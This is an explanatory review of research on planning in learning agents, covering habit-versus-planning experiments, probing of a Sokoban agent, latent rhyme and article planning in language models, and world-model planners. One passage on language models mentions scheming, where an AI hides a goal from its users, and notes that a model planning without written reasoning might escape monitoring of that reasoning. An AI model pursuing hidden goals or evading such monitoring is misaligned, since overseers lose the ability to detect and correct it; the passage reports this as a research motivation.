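| Unusual screen, no win | Other choice | Same choice |

Seventeen people played 201 trials each. As a group, they tended to repeat a choice that had led to a win, as habit predicts, but the effect of a win also depended on whether they had reached the usual screen, as planning predicts. The habit pattern was clear in 14 people and the planning pattern in 10, and seven people showed both. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixed the two kinds of value, and the median weight on planning was 39%.

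They also scanned the players' brains. Earlier studies had linked activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, to the errors that drive model-free learning. In this task, the activity reflected the predictions of both methods, in proportions that matched each person's choices. Daw and colleagues concluded that the brain may not have a separate model-free learner.

### Habits that look like plans

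Planning doesn't help in this task, so it is odd that people planned. When Akam and colleagues simulated the task, a model-free agent won on 55.8% of trials and a planner on 55.7%, compared with 50% for random choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reached the same conclusion from its own simulations. The routes and rewards are so unpredictable that knowing the task well helps very little. People may plan anyway because the experimenter has explained how the task works, but animals tend to give up on effortful strategies that don't earn more reward.

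Akam and colleagues therefore studied a simpler version. Each first choice leads to its usual screen 80% of the time, there is no second choice, and one screen pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the two swapping places every so often. The planner now wins on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%. But the changes that make planning worthwhile also make it easier to imitate. Consider an agent with four fixed responses:

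- After a win on pink, choose A.
- After a win on blue, choose B.
- After no win on pink, choose B.
- After no win on blue, choose A.

This agent chooses exactly as the planning column of the table predicts. For example, if it chose A, landed on blue and won, it switches to B. But it never works out where A or B leads. It can learn all four responses from reward alone, because a win on pink means that A is probably the better choice next time. Researchers can distinguish it from a planner by checking whether older results affect its choices. They still affect a planner's choices because its estimates build up over many trials, while this agent uses only the latest result.

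Akam and colleagues also describe a habit that is harder to distinguish from planning. The agent keeps a running estimate of which screen currently leads to reward more often and has one fixed response for each case. Older results affect its choices much as they affect a planner's, and it gets rewarded about as often. In simulated data, the researchers could still tell the two apart by fitting a model of each agent and checking which fitted better. With a real animal, this works only if the right habit is among the models being compared.

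The standard analysis can go wrong even when an agent is purely reactive. In the simplified task, the simulated model-free agent seemed to take the unusual screens into account, although it wasn't programmed to. An agent with a strong preference has usually found the better option, which produces more wins on the usual screen and more losses on the unusual one. After those trials, the agent repeats its choice because its preference was already strong. Akam and colleagues removed this effect by accounting for whether each choice had been the better one. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* also examines how changes to the task alter the pattern expected from each strategy.

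Artificial networks raise the same difficulty. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues used a model-free method to train a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, on the two-step task. They then froze its weights so that it could adapt only through its memory, and it produced the planner's pattern. The network may have learned a habit like the ones above or something closer to planning, and we can't tell which from the pattern alone.

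Researchers can also mistake planning for habit. In 2020, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported that nearly all the signs of habit disappeared when they gave people more detailed instructions. They also showed that someone who plans with a mistaken idea of the task can appear to mix planning with habit. Some of the 61% weight that Daw and colleagues' model gave to habit may therefore reflect confusion about the rules.

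One remedy is to vary where each first choice usually leads, as well as the rewards. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version for mice that does this. After a reversal, A usually leads to the place B used to lead to, so "after a win on pink, choose A" becomes a bad rule. The four-response habit then fails, though a reflex with a longer memory could in principle learn to track the reversals as well.

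### Reading a Sokoban player's plans

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The version in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas Bush and colleagues, has an 8 × 8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it, but can't pull. A box in a corner can never move again, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A single push into a corner that isn't a target therefore makes the level unsolvable, although the player can still move around.

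The agent they studied is a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning from 250 million steps of play. It has no separate world model, but its memory is laid out like the board, with three layers that each hold 32 numbers for every square. The agent updates this memory three times before each move. Agents of this type outperform MuZero at Sokoban and do better with extra time to compute. These results are consistent with planning, but a good set of learned rules of thumb might also produce them.

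Bush and colleagues set three conditions for saying that the agent plans:

1. It forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

These conditions don't require an explicit world model, only that the agent predicts consequences somehow.

The researchers looked for plans using linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a weighted sum of the numbers in a network's internal activity. For every square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which direction. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe had only 160 weights, and similar probes applied to the raw board instead of the agent's memory did far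 worse. The information was therefore in the agent's memory, and the probes had not solved the puzzles themselves.

When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing. The paths grew as the agent updated its memory, some forward from a box and others backward from a target, with several growing at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which can greatly reduce the number of routes to check. If each step offers three options, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible ten-step routes, but two five-step searches that meet in the middle cover only 2 × 3⁵ = 486. MuZero, by comparison, searches only forward.

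In some levels, the agent first planned a direct route that wouldn't work and then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it changed which box it assigned to which target. These cases are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but they are weaker than the other evidence because they are selected examples.

When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 more memory updates, the plans they read from its memory became better predictions of its later actions. They also tested copies of the agent saved at different points in its training. It began to solve more levels with extra time at about the stage when they could first read plans from its memory.

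To test whether the plans affected behaviour, the researchers changed them. They designed levels with a short route and a slightly different long route, and the agent normally took the short one. A probe's weights for "never" correspond to a direction in the agent's memory, and adding that direction at a square pushes the memory towards "never" there. The researchers added this direction along the short route, and also added the direction for the first move of the long route. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random directions of similar size.

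| Memory layer | Agent's route | Agent's route, random | Box's route | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between sets, so the 56% for boxes in the first layer is weaker evidence than it seems. In the third layer, the difference is hard to explain unless the agent uses these representations to decide where to push boxes. The researchers also give examples in which the whole plan in the agent's memory moved to the long route after they changed a few squares.

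An agent can therefore learn to plan without being given a world model or a search procedure. "Model-free" describes how this agent learned, and it would be a mistake to call it reactive for that reason. The conditions favoured planning, though, because the agent's memory has the same shape as the board and looking ahead helps solve the puzzle. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

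Earlier evidence came from chess. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found that the network behind Leela Chess Zero internally represents its predictions of later moves, and that in some positions these representations affect its current move. Bush and colleagues regard this as evidence of look-ahead but not of a wider ability to plan. Still, a chess program with its search switched off may do some look-ahead inside its network.

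### Unspoken plans in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the right token sometimes depends on a word that comes later. After "Someone who handles financial records is", for instance, the model must choose "a" or "an" before it writes the noun. If it already represents "accountant" internally, it can correctly choose "an".

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) recount in *What's the Plan?* that a representation of "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. When Lindsey's team suppressed that representation, the model changed both the last word and the words leading up to it, writing "His hunger was a powerful habit".

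*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines latent planning as having an internal representation of a future word or idea that meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model to produce that word or idea later (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write a context that fits it (backward planning).

The definition excludes some things that a probe would pick up. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can probably predict several numbers ahead, but the model doesn't need to plan. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may represent Austin before it writes "is", but it would have written "is" anyway. But the definition doesn't require the model to compare alternatives. A model could settle on "accountant" immediately and work back from it. Latent planning therefore requires less than planning in the sense used so far,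 where an agent scores several possible futures.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five models from the Qwen-3 family, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). When "an" was correct, the largest model wrote it more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". An inability to work out the answer doesn't fully explain the failures, because in a similar test, models below 14 billion parameters could calculate how many dogs were left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

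To find the cause, the researchers used transcoders, extra networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a small number of active features, most with a recognizable meaning. In the accountant example, a feature for the word "accountant" activated other features that favoured "an". Switching off such planning features made the models worse at choosing "an", and boosting them fivefold in cases where the models had failed made the models much better at it. Boosting worked even in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, which seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism. Neither change had much effect when the right word was "a", perhaps because models choose "a" by default.

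The "accountant" feature favours "an" mostly through intermediate features that select the article. When the researchers boosted "accountant" while holding all the other features fixed, most of the benefit to "an" disappeared. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the feature favours "an" directly.

The Qwen models did less well at rhyming, which requires planning over a longer distance. The largest model completed about 60% of couplets with an exact rhyme. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the new second line did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original line did. The models usually seemed to write the line first and retrieve the rhyme near its end, though they occasionally planned a short phrase, such as "in the night".

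Maar and colleagues found backward planning much more widely, in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between a model's activity after lines with one rhyme and after lines with another, then added that difference to the model's activity at the end of a new first line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", one model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

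They then removed the first line and the final word of the second, and asked the same model to complete the second line. Every model supplied a word with the planned rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have led towards the rhyme. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those trained further to follow instructions. Steering models towards a different answer to a question also changed whether they wrote "a" or "an" before it.

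The two studies' results may differ partly because of how they tested the words leading up to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and continued to steer the model, so it had a strong cue to the rhyme regardless of the second line's wording. Maar and colleagues removed that cue, which would make a small effect of the wording easier to detect. They also counted any result above chance as a success. Both results are compatible with small models planning a little and larger ones planning somewhat more.

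It is also unclear where a model stores its plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Probes could often predict the second line's rhyme from the model's activity at the line break, and they did so better in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in every other model, although replacing the activity at the last word of the first line worked well in most of them.

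In most of these models, the rhyme can be read at the line break, but the model relies on the earlier word it has to rhyme with, not on the information stored at the break. The model could still be planning, since it could use that word early in the second line to choose its phrasing. But a probe can mislead on its own, which is why Bush and colleagues needed to change the Sokoban agent's plans as well as read them. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another.

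The same caution applies to Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*. They prompted two models, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, for long lists of random human heights and tried to predict later numbers from the models' earlier activity. The predictions were good only a short distance ahead, but they improved as the lists grew. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model's first plan is unreliable because a prompt written by a person is slightly unfamiliar to it, and that the plan becomes more stable once the model has more of its own text to work from. But they didn't intervene on the activity, and a list that has fallen into a pattern becomes easier to predict whether or not the model is planning.

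These researchers care about unwritten plans partly because of scheming, in which an AI system pursues a goal that it hides from the people using it. In experiments, other researchers have induced models to scheme and caught them by reading their written reasoning. A model that could plan without writing out its reasoning might escape this monitoring. Ma and Rui add that tests of behaviour may underestimate how much a model plans.

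Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in the Qwen models, and none of their experiments involved a hidden goal. They are more concerned that models may come to plan more. In ordinary language-model training, a model that predicts "a" where "an" was needed is still given the correct word before it predicts the next one, so it is penalized little for failing to plan. In reinforcement learning on its own text, a model has to continue from its own earlier choices, and they suggest that this may encourage planning. Monitoring for planning is still difficult because their method requires a set of transcoders for each model, and few exist for large models.

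## Does imagining futures help in situations absent from training?

A planner should have the advantage in a new situation, because it can work out an answer it didn't learn in training. On the map of four places, planning let the agent find a route it had never taken. Larger experiments give mixed results. Some agents that simulate futures succeed where reactive agents nearly always fail, while others gain very little. In one test, a reactive agent reached its goal every time, while the planner did so only a third of the time.

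### MuZero without its search

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues tested whether MuZero's search matters most for choosing actions during training, computing training targets, or choosing actions after training. They removed the deeper search from some of these steps and kept it in others. Their eight tasks included Sokoban, two Atari games, Go on a small board and the control of simulated bodies. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0% and the complete MuZero gets 100%.

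| Where the agent searched more than one step ahead | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions in the test | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from searching during training. An agent that trained with search but acted without it in the test kept about 90% of the full score. In a separate comparison, searching during the test added 7.4 points, and only Go and swinging a two-part pendulum upright gained a lot from it. Even in training, looking two steps ahead was enough to produce reasonably good policies for Sokoban and Go. More search could also lower scores. When trained agents ran 625 simulations per move, far more than in training, their median score was 4.7 points below the standard agent's.

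Those scores come from tasks the agents had trained on. To test unfamiliar situations, Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified Pac-Man and then moved them to new mazes. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. They then let the agents search with the game itself, which made every predicted step correct. This helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training on the new mazes.

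Perfect predictions weren't enough because the search also relied on MuZero's value estimates and policy prior, both learned from the old mazes. In another test, the researchers replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the prior. Their version of Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one and pick the action with the highest estimated value. With only the value estimates to guide it, this agent did much worse than the policy prior alone, even when it searched with the real game.

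Their explanation is that MuZero learns values mostly from states its own policy leads to, so its estimates for moves it would rarely make can be badly wrong. Without the prior, nothing steers the search away from those moves. Suppose there is one good move with a correct estimate and four bad moves, each with an independent one-in-five chance of a higher estimate. An agent that picks the move with the highest estimate will choose a bad one 59% of the time.

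### Two rooms and a door

A planner can score imagined futures without learned values. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests one that scores each future by its distance from an image of the goal, much as *LeWorldModel* does. The planner must move a dot through a picture of two rooms, joined by one door, to a random point in the other room within 200 steps. The training data contain three million recorded steps and no rewards.

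Sobal and colleagues compared the planner with five model-free methods. Four are goal-conditioned learners, which are reactive policies that take a goal as input and learn from goals reached in the recorded trajectories. The fifth, HILP, learns a latent space in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them. It also learns a policy that can move in any direction through that space, so it can reach a goal by moving towards it.

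In the ordinary data, about 35% of trajectories pass through the door. The researchers also made a dataset of the same size in which none do.

| Method | Good data | No trajectory through the door |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 80% | 34% |
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL (goal-conditioned) | 96% | 26% |
| GCIQL (goal-conditioned) | 94% | 22% |
| CRL (goal-conditioned) | 89% | 15% |
| GCBC (goal-conditioned) | 86% | 8% |

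With good data, the planner came last. Sobal and colleagues suggest that it learns only how the dot moves, so it can't benefit from the recorded routes as fully as the other methods. Without the door crossings, it did better than the goal-conditioned learners, though its lead over HIQL is small given that HIQL's results varied by about 14 points between training runs. More surprisingly, HILP got a perfect score. It had learned how far apart places are, which was enough for stitching.

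The planner and HILP did better than the goal-conditioned learners when the recordings were poor. Crossing from one corner to another takes about 90 steps, and when the researchers cut the recordings to 16 steps each, the goal-conditioned learners failed while the planner and HILP kept working. The same happened when the recorded dot moved at random and rarely got far from where it started. With only a few thousand recorded steps, the planner did best, at almost 50%.

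HILP lost its advantage when the maze layout changed. In another environment, the researchers trained every method on random movement in 5 to 40 small mazes and tested it on mazes it had never encountered. All six methods reached at least 97% success on a single fixed maze, but only the planner succeeded reliably in unfamiliar ones, even after training on five mazes. HILP's distance estimates had presumably adapted to the old walls, whereas the planner could observe the new walls and predict that they would block its movement.

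The planner also adapted better to a new task in the two rooms, avoiding a pursuer. It only had to reverse its score to look for futures far from the pursuer instead of close to a goal. HILP could reverse its direction of travel, but it escaped less often. The researchers left out the goal-conditioned learners because their policies can represent approaching a place but not avoiding one.

These worlds were simple and had no randomness, and Sobal and colleagues don't know whether the results would carry over to physical robots. Still, the maze result is one of the most direct examples of imagined futures helping in a situation absent from training.

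### Sokoban with more boxes

*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes Agima, a network that proposes a move, generates an image of the board after that move, and uses the image to propose the next one. The researchers trained it on expert solutions to Sokoban puzzles with two boxes, then tested it on puzzles with four, showing it the real board only once every five moves. Agima solved 40% of the four-box puzzles, while a version of the same network that learned from the same solutions without generating images solved 2%.

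Similar tests used larger mazes, larger Pac-Man boards and a T-shaped block that the agent had to push into place from unfamiliar positions. The researchers also replaced Agima's images with either blank grey ones or correct images of what its moves would lead to.

| Task | Trained without images | Agima's own images | Blank images | Correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 2% | 40% | 1% | 43% |
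| Pac-Man | 1% | 37% | 0% | 81% |
| Maze | 23% | 40% | 8% | 69% |
| Pushing a block | 1% | 18% | 1% | 47% |

The content of the images clearly matters, so extra computation alone can't explain the gain. The blank images exaggerate the effect somewhat, because Agima never trained with them. In the maze, Agima did worse with blank images than the network that had never learned to imagine. The correct images are a fairer test. They hardly helped in Sokoban, where Agima's predictions were evidently good enough, but they added between 29 and 44 points in the other tasks.

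It is less clear that the 40% comes from planning. This version of Agima imagined one sequence of moves and carried it out without comparing it to another. When it could see the real board after every move, it solved 47% of the four-box puzzles. So the imagined boards mostly helped the agent keep track of the boxes when it couldn't see the real board.

The researchers trained other versions to compare futures, and tested them without letting them see the board after the start. One version imagined two complete plans before it chose. On two-box puzzles where a harmless-looking push proves fatal several moves later, this raised success from 22% to 60%. The benefit did not carry over to four-box puzzles of the same kind, where success fell from 27% to 24%. Another version tried out single alternative moves along the way, which raised success from 22% to 32% on four-box puzzles with several tempting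 dead ends.

Further training by trial and error on three-box puzzles helped every version that used images, including on four-box puzzles. The version without images improved from almost nothing to about 15% on its training puzzles but stayed near zero on the four-box ones. The version that compared complete plans also learned to imagine a second plan only after predicting that the first would fail.

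Agima's advantage shrinks when it goes a long time without seeing the real world. With no observations after the start, it solved 19% of the four-box puzzles and only 3% of the mazes, and it pushed the block no better than the network without images. It is not always the best choice over short stretches either. When agents saw the maze every third move, Qwen3-VL-8B, a different network trained on the same expert moves without images, solved 85% of the mazes, while Agima solved 59%.

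The researchers also tested two general-purpose models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 20% and 6% of the four-box puzzles, respectively, when shown the board every five moves. Neither model was trained specifically for these games, and both companies have since released stronger models, so these results are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

### A goal beyond the end of the rollout

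Planners can fail to reach distant targets even when their predictions are perfect. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested a planner on a simulated robot arm, with tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. The planner imagined five steps for each candidate sequence of actions and chose the sequence that came closest to a target. With the simulator itself as its world model, it succeeded 92% of the time when targets were five steps ahead, but only 41% when they were twenty steps ahead. With a learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps, which suggests that accumulating prediction errors were not the main cause of failure.

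The score caused the failure. For example, an agent might stand against a fence with food 2 metres away on the other side and the nearest gap 4 metres to its left. The detour takes ten one-metre steps: four left, two forward and four right. With five-step rollouts, the planner correctly predicts that every step towards the gap will take it further from the food, so it stays where it is. With ten-step rollouts, it finds that the detour ends at the food.

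A robot arm faces the same problem when it has to move its gripper away from an object to get into position. With five-step rollouts, the learned models could reliably rank an expert's next actions above random ones only for targets up to five or ten steps ahead, depending on which image network they used. An expert took between 16 and 53 steps to complete the tasks. Longer rollouts extended the models' range, but making the predictor 81 times larger did not, even though it improved the predictions.

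Alrasheed and colleagues then had a learned model control the arm through whole tasks.

| Planner | Success |
|---|---|
| Five-step rollouts, no observations after the start | 23% |
| Five-step rollouts, observing and replanning after each step | 30% |
| Thirty-step rollouts with replanning, same computation | 47% |
| Thirty-step rollouts with replanning, six times the computation | 52% |
| Five-step rollouts with replanning and subgoals five steps ahead | 76% |

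Replanning helped less than the trolley example might suggest. The trolley's controller could recover from a slip by searching again, but an agent whose score favors the wrong plans will make the same mistake when it replans, even if a new observation shows where it is. Feedback was more useful with long rollouts, where it raised success from 36% to 52%.

The 76% result calls for more caution because the subgoals came from an expert's run through the same episode, which a robot facing a new task will not have. The planner only had to follow the expert's route in short stages. The predictions still mattered, because in a related test, a planner with the same kind of subgoals but an untrained predictor succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes.

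In a final experiment, a trained robot policy proposed eight sequences of actions, and the world model picked the one that came closest to an expert subgoal. This raised success from 65% to 77% on the main tasks. On close variants of familiar tasks, such as closing a tap instead of opening it, success rose from 25% to 49%. On tasks with new objects or new kinds of movement, including hammering and basketball, success stayed near zero with or without the world model. The world model can only choose among the policy's proposals, so it can't help if none of them are useful.

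### Why the results differ

Whether imagining futures helps depends partly on what has changed since training. The new mazes in Sobal and colleagues' study had walls in different places, but walls still blocked the way, and the agent could see them. Extra boxes in Sokoban move by the same rule as the first two. In both cases, the world model could reuse what it had learned about single steps. The dataset without door crossings was harder for the planner because no recording showed the dot going through the doorway, so the model had to predict that step without any examples.

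The results also depend on how the agent judges the end of a rollout. Hamrick and colleagues' agents had perfect predictions in the new Pac-Man mazes, but they used value estimates from the old ones. A planner that measures its distance from a picture of the goal doesn't need those estimates, which probably explains why one kind of planner coped with new mazes and the other didn't. However, simple distance can mislead the planner when there is a fence, because it ranks standing opposite the food above standing at the gap, and a good value estimate would rank them the other way round. Sobal and colleagues' mazes were only four cells wide, so a rollout could cover much of the route and the distance at its end was less likely to mislead.

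The size of a planner's advantage also depends on the reactive policy it is compared with. When Hamrick and colleagues turned off search at test time, the remaining policy had already learned from hundreds of thousands of searches, so more search could add little. The policy compared with Agima had only imitated expert moves, and it had to choose five at a time without seeing the board. The goal-conditioned policies had trained only on goals that lay within a single recording. HILP didn't have that restriction, and its perfect score suggests that the other reactive policies failed at the door because of how they were trained, rather than because a reactive policy can't solve the problem.

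### The cost of planning at test time

In the two rooms, the planner took 13.44 seconds to complete an episode of 200 steps, and a goal-conditioned reflex took 0.12 seconds. The planner therefore needed about 0.07 seconds per step, which might be acceptable for a slow robot but is roughly 100 times as long as the reflex needed. HILP runs about as fast as the goal-conditioned reflex, so it was far faster than the planner in the door test, and it was also far more successful.

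The amount of computation depends on the number and length of the imagined futures. For each step of the robot arm, Alrasheed and colleagues' planner imagined 100 sequences of five steps and refined them over three rounds, for a total of 1,500 predicted steps. Sequences of thirty steps raise the total to 9,000. When the researchers used only 17 long sequences to keep the total near 1,500, the planner still did much better on that task than with 100 short ones. The long sequences extended far enough to reach the goal, unlike the short ones.

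*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language agents, describes a choice between shallow lookahead, which takes little compute but considers only the near future, and deep tree search, which needs exponentially more compute as it looks further ahead.

Planning in larger units can reduce the computation required. In *Lifting Embodied World Models for Planning and Control*, Wang, Darrell and colleagues (2026) work with a simulated human body whose movement takes 48 numbers per time step, so a planner would have to search for 384 numbers over eight steps. Their planner instead searches for only eight numbers, which specify four points in the camera image, one each for the pelvis, the head and the two hands. It leaves familiar details, such as how to reach, to a small trained policy that works out the eight steps of joint movements needed to bring those body parts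 to the chosen points. This method used less computation than a search over joint movements and left the joints 3.8 times closer to their goal positions on average. It also worked in surroundings that the policy had not seen in training.

An agent can also do its imagining before it has to act. Dreamer 4, which practised in its world model and plays Minecraft without planning ahead, was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recordings, with no practice in the game. It succeeded in fewer than one episode in a hundred, but the task is very long, and Minecraft generates a new landscape for each world, so the agent couldn't repeat a recorded route. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap also found that imagined practice took it further than imitating the recorded players. This is strong evidence that background planning helps in unfamiliar landscapes, but it doesn't show that Dreamer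 4 could adapt immediately if the rules of the game changed.

### Do language models use a simulator?

Language-model agents can be given a simulator and choose whether to use it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that accept images. Each model could try an action in an exact copy of its environment before taking it for real. The four tasks were Sokoban, crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding the way through a building, and moving objects with a robot arm. The table shows five of the models.

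| Model | Episodes in which it used the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Only the two GPT-5 models did better on average with the simulator. GPT-5's success rate rose from 6% to 14% in Sokoban and from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake task, but it did slightly worse at navigation. When every model had to simulate before acting, average success fell on all four tasks. Agents often simulated repeatedly without making progress, or misread the simulator's output.

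Episodes with more simulator calls tended to end in failure. The calls may not have caused the failures, since a struggling agent has more reason to use the simulator. The step limit may also have contributed, because simulated moves counted towards it and left fewer real moves for reaching the goal. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so the results may not hold for current models, which are much better at using tools.

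Most language agents don't have an exact simulator and must predict outcomes themselves. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) asked whether these predictions contain anything the agent could not already use. They collected 1,590 decisions from a simulated household, each with four possible actions, and calculated the best one. Three models rated the actions with different notes attached. When the note gave the true outcome, the models chose correctly 8 to 11 percentage points more often. When it gave the model's own prediction, accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +0.1 points.

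The models did use the notes, since swapping the predictions between actions reduced accuracy by 5 to 8 points. But the choice often depended on whether an action would work at all. For example, an agent can't take a cup from a table it has walked away from. Llama-3.1-8B predicted success for 86% of the actions that would fail. The two larger models recognised more of these failures, but mostly for actions they had already rated last, so the predictions were either wrong or redundant. Predictions from one of the larger models improved Llama's accuracy by 5 points because they contained information it lacked.

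Over complete episodes in 134 unfamiliar households, by contrast, Qwen3.8-27B completed 81.3% of its tasks when it rated actions without notes and 90.3% when it first wrote a prediction for each action. When it was given the true outcomes instead, it completed 88.8%, no better than with its own predictions. Yet those predictions were poor. When the agent predicted that it would find the object it was looking for, the object was there only 32% of the time.

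Chen and Chen explain this with a further test, in which the note only repeated what the agent had last seen in each place. This produced two thirds of the improvement, so much of the apparent benefit of foresight in this experiment came from memory. An agent may overlook that it looked in a cupboard twenty steps earlier, and writing a prediction about the cupboard reminds it. The agent did return to places less often when it wrote predictions.

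Their result makes other successes harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues' agent, which decides how far ahead to imagine, completed 36% of tasks in the same kind of household without extra training, compared with 17% for ReAct. After training, it completed 85%, compared with 68% for a model that had only imitated experts. On simulated science experiments absent from its training, it scored 59% against 49%. But a rival method that learns to predict outcomes during training, and doesn't imagine them before acting, scored 83% on the household tasks and 58% on the science experiments. Learning how the environment works seems to account for most of the gain over imitation, and imagining outcomes before acting seems to add a few percentage points at most.

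Other people make prediction harder still. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tests language models as simulators of a game in which several players move at once. The simulator helped the agent choose its move when it knew everyone else's, but when it didn't, its plans succeeded more often in the simulator than in the real game. Giving the agent more plans to choose from raised the predicted benefit of the best one, but the real benefit stayed near zero.

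## How should an agent act when it does not trust its predictions?

Any planner with an imperfect world model can overrate the plan it chooses, as the agent in the multi-player game did. It picks the plan with the best predicted outcome, which may look good because the plan is good or because the model is wrong about it. An agent can allow for these errors, but it first needs to know what kind of uncertainty it faces.

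### Chance and ignorance

Suppose the agent at the junction has taken the left path hundreds of times and knows that it has food worth 10 on half of all days, at random. The agent has never taken the right path and knows only that it leads either to an orchard, which always has food worth 10, or to a bare field. It considers the two equally likely. The averaged prediction for the next trip is the same for both paths. Each has a 0.5 probability of returning 10 and otherwise returns nothing, so the expected return is 5.

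The paths are very different if the agent will make ten trips. Ten trips to the left return 50 on average, and between 20 and 80 about 98% of the time. Ten trips to the right return either 100 or 0. The agent can also try the right path once and switch to the left if it finds a field. This returns 100 if there is an orchard and 9 × 5 = 45 on average if there isn't, so its expected return is 72.5. The averaged prediction for one trip doesn't show this opportunity because it omits that every trip to the right will turn out the same way.

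An agent's predictions can be uncertain because the world is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the agent lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). More experience can reduce only the second kind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, a planner that uses five neural networks to distinguish the two. Each network learns from a different random resampling of the same data and predicts a bell curve for the next state. The width of the curves measures randomness, and the disagreement between their centres measures the agent's ignorance, since the networks tend to disagree more where they have less data.

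For the junction, two models are enough, one with the orchard and one with the field.

| | Left path | Right path |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return, orchard model | 5 | 10 |
| Expected return, field model | 5 | 0 |
| Variance within each model (chance) | 25 | 0 |
| Variance between the models' averages (ignorance) | 0 | 25 |
| Total variance | 25 | 25 |

### The optimiser's curse

When an agent with uncertain estimates picks the option that looks best out of many, it tends to overestimate that option's value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even if each estimate is right on average.

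Suppose ten options are all truly worth 0, and the agent's estimates have independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for any one option averages 0, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54. The agent therefore expects 1.54 and gets 0. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives the general formula for the average of the highest of n estimates:

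E[highest] = ∫ v × n × F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ × f(v) dv,

where f is the bell curve and F(v) is the probability that a single estimate falls below v.

| Number of options | Apparent value of the best | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |

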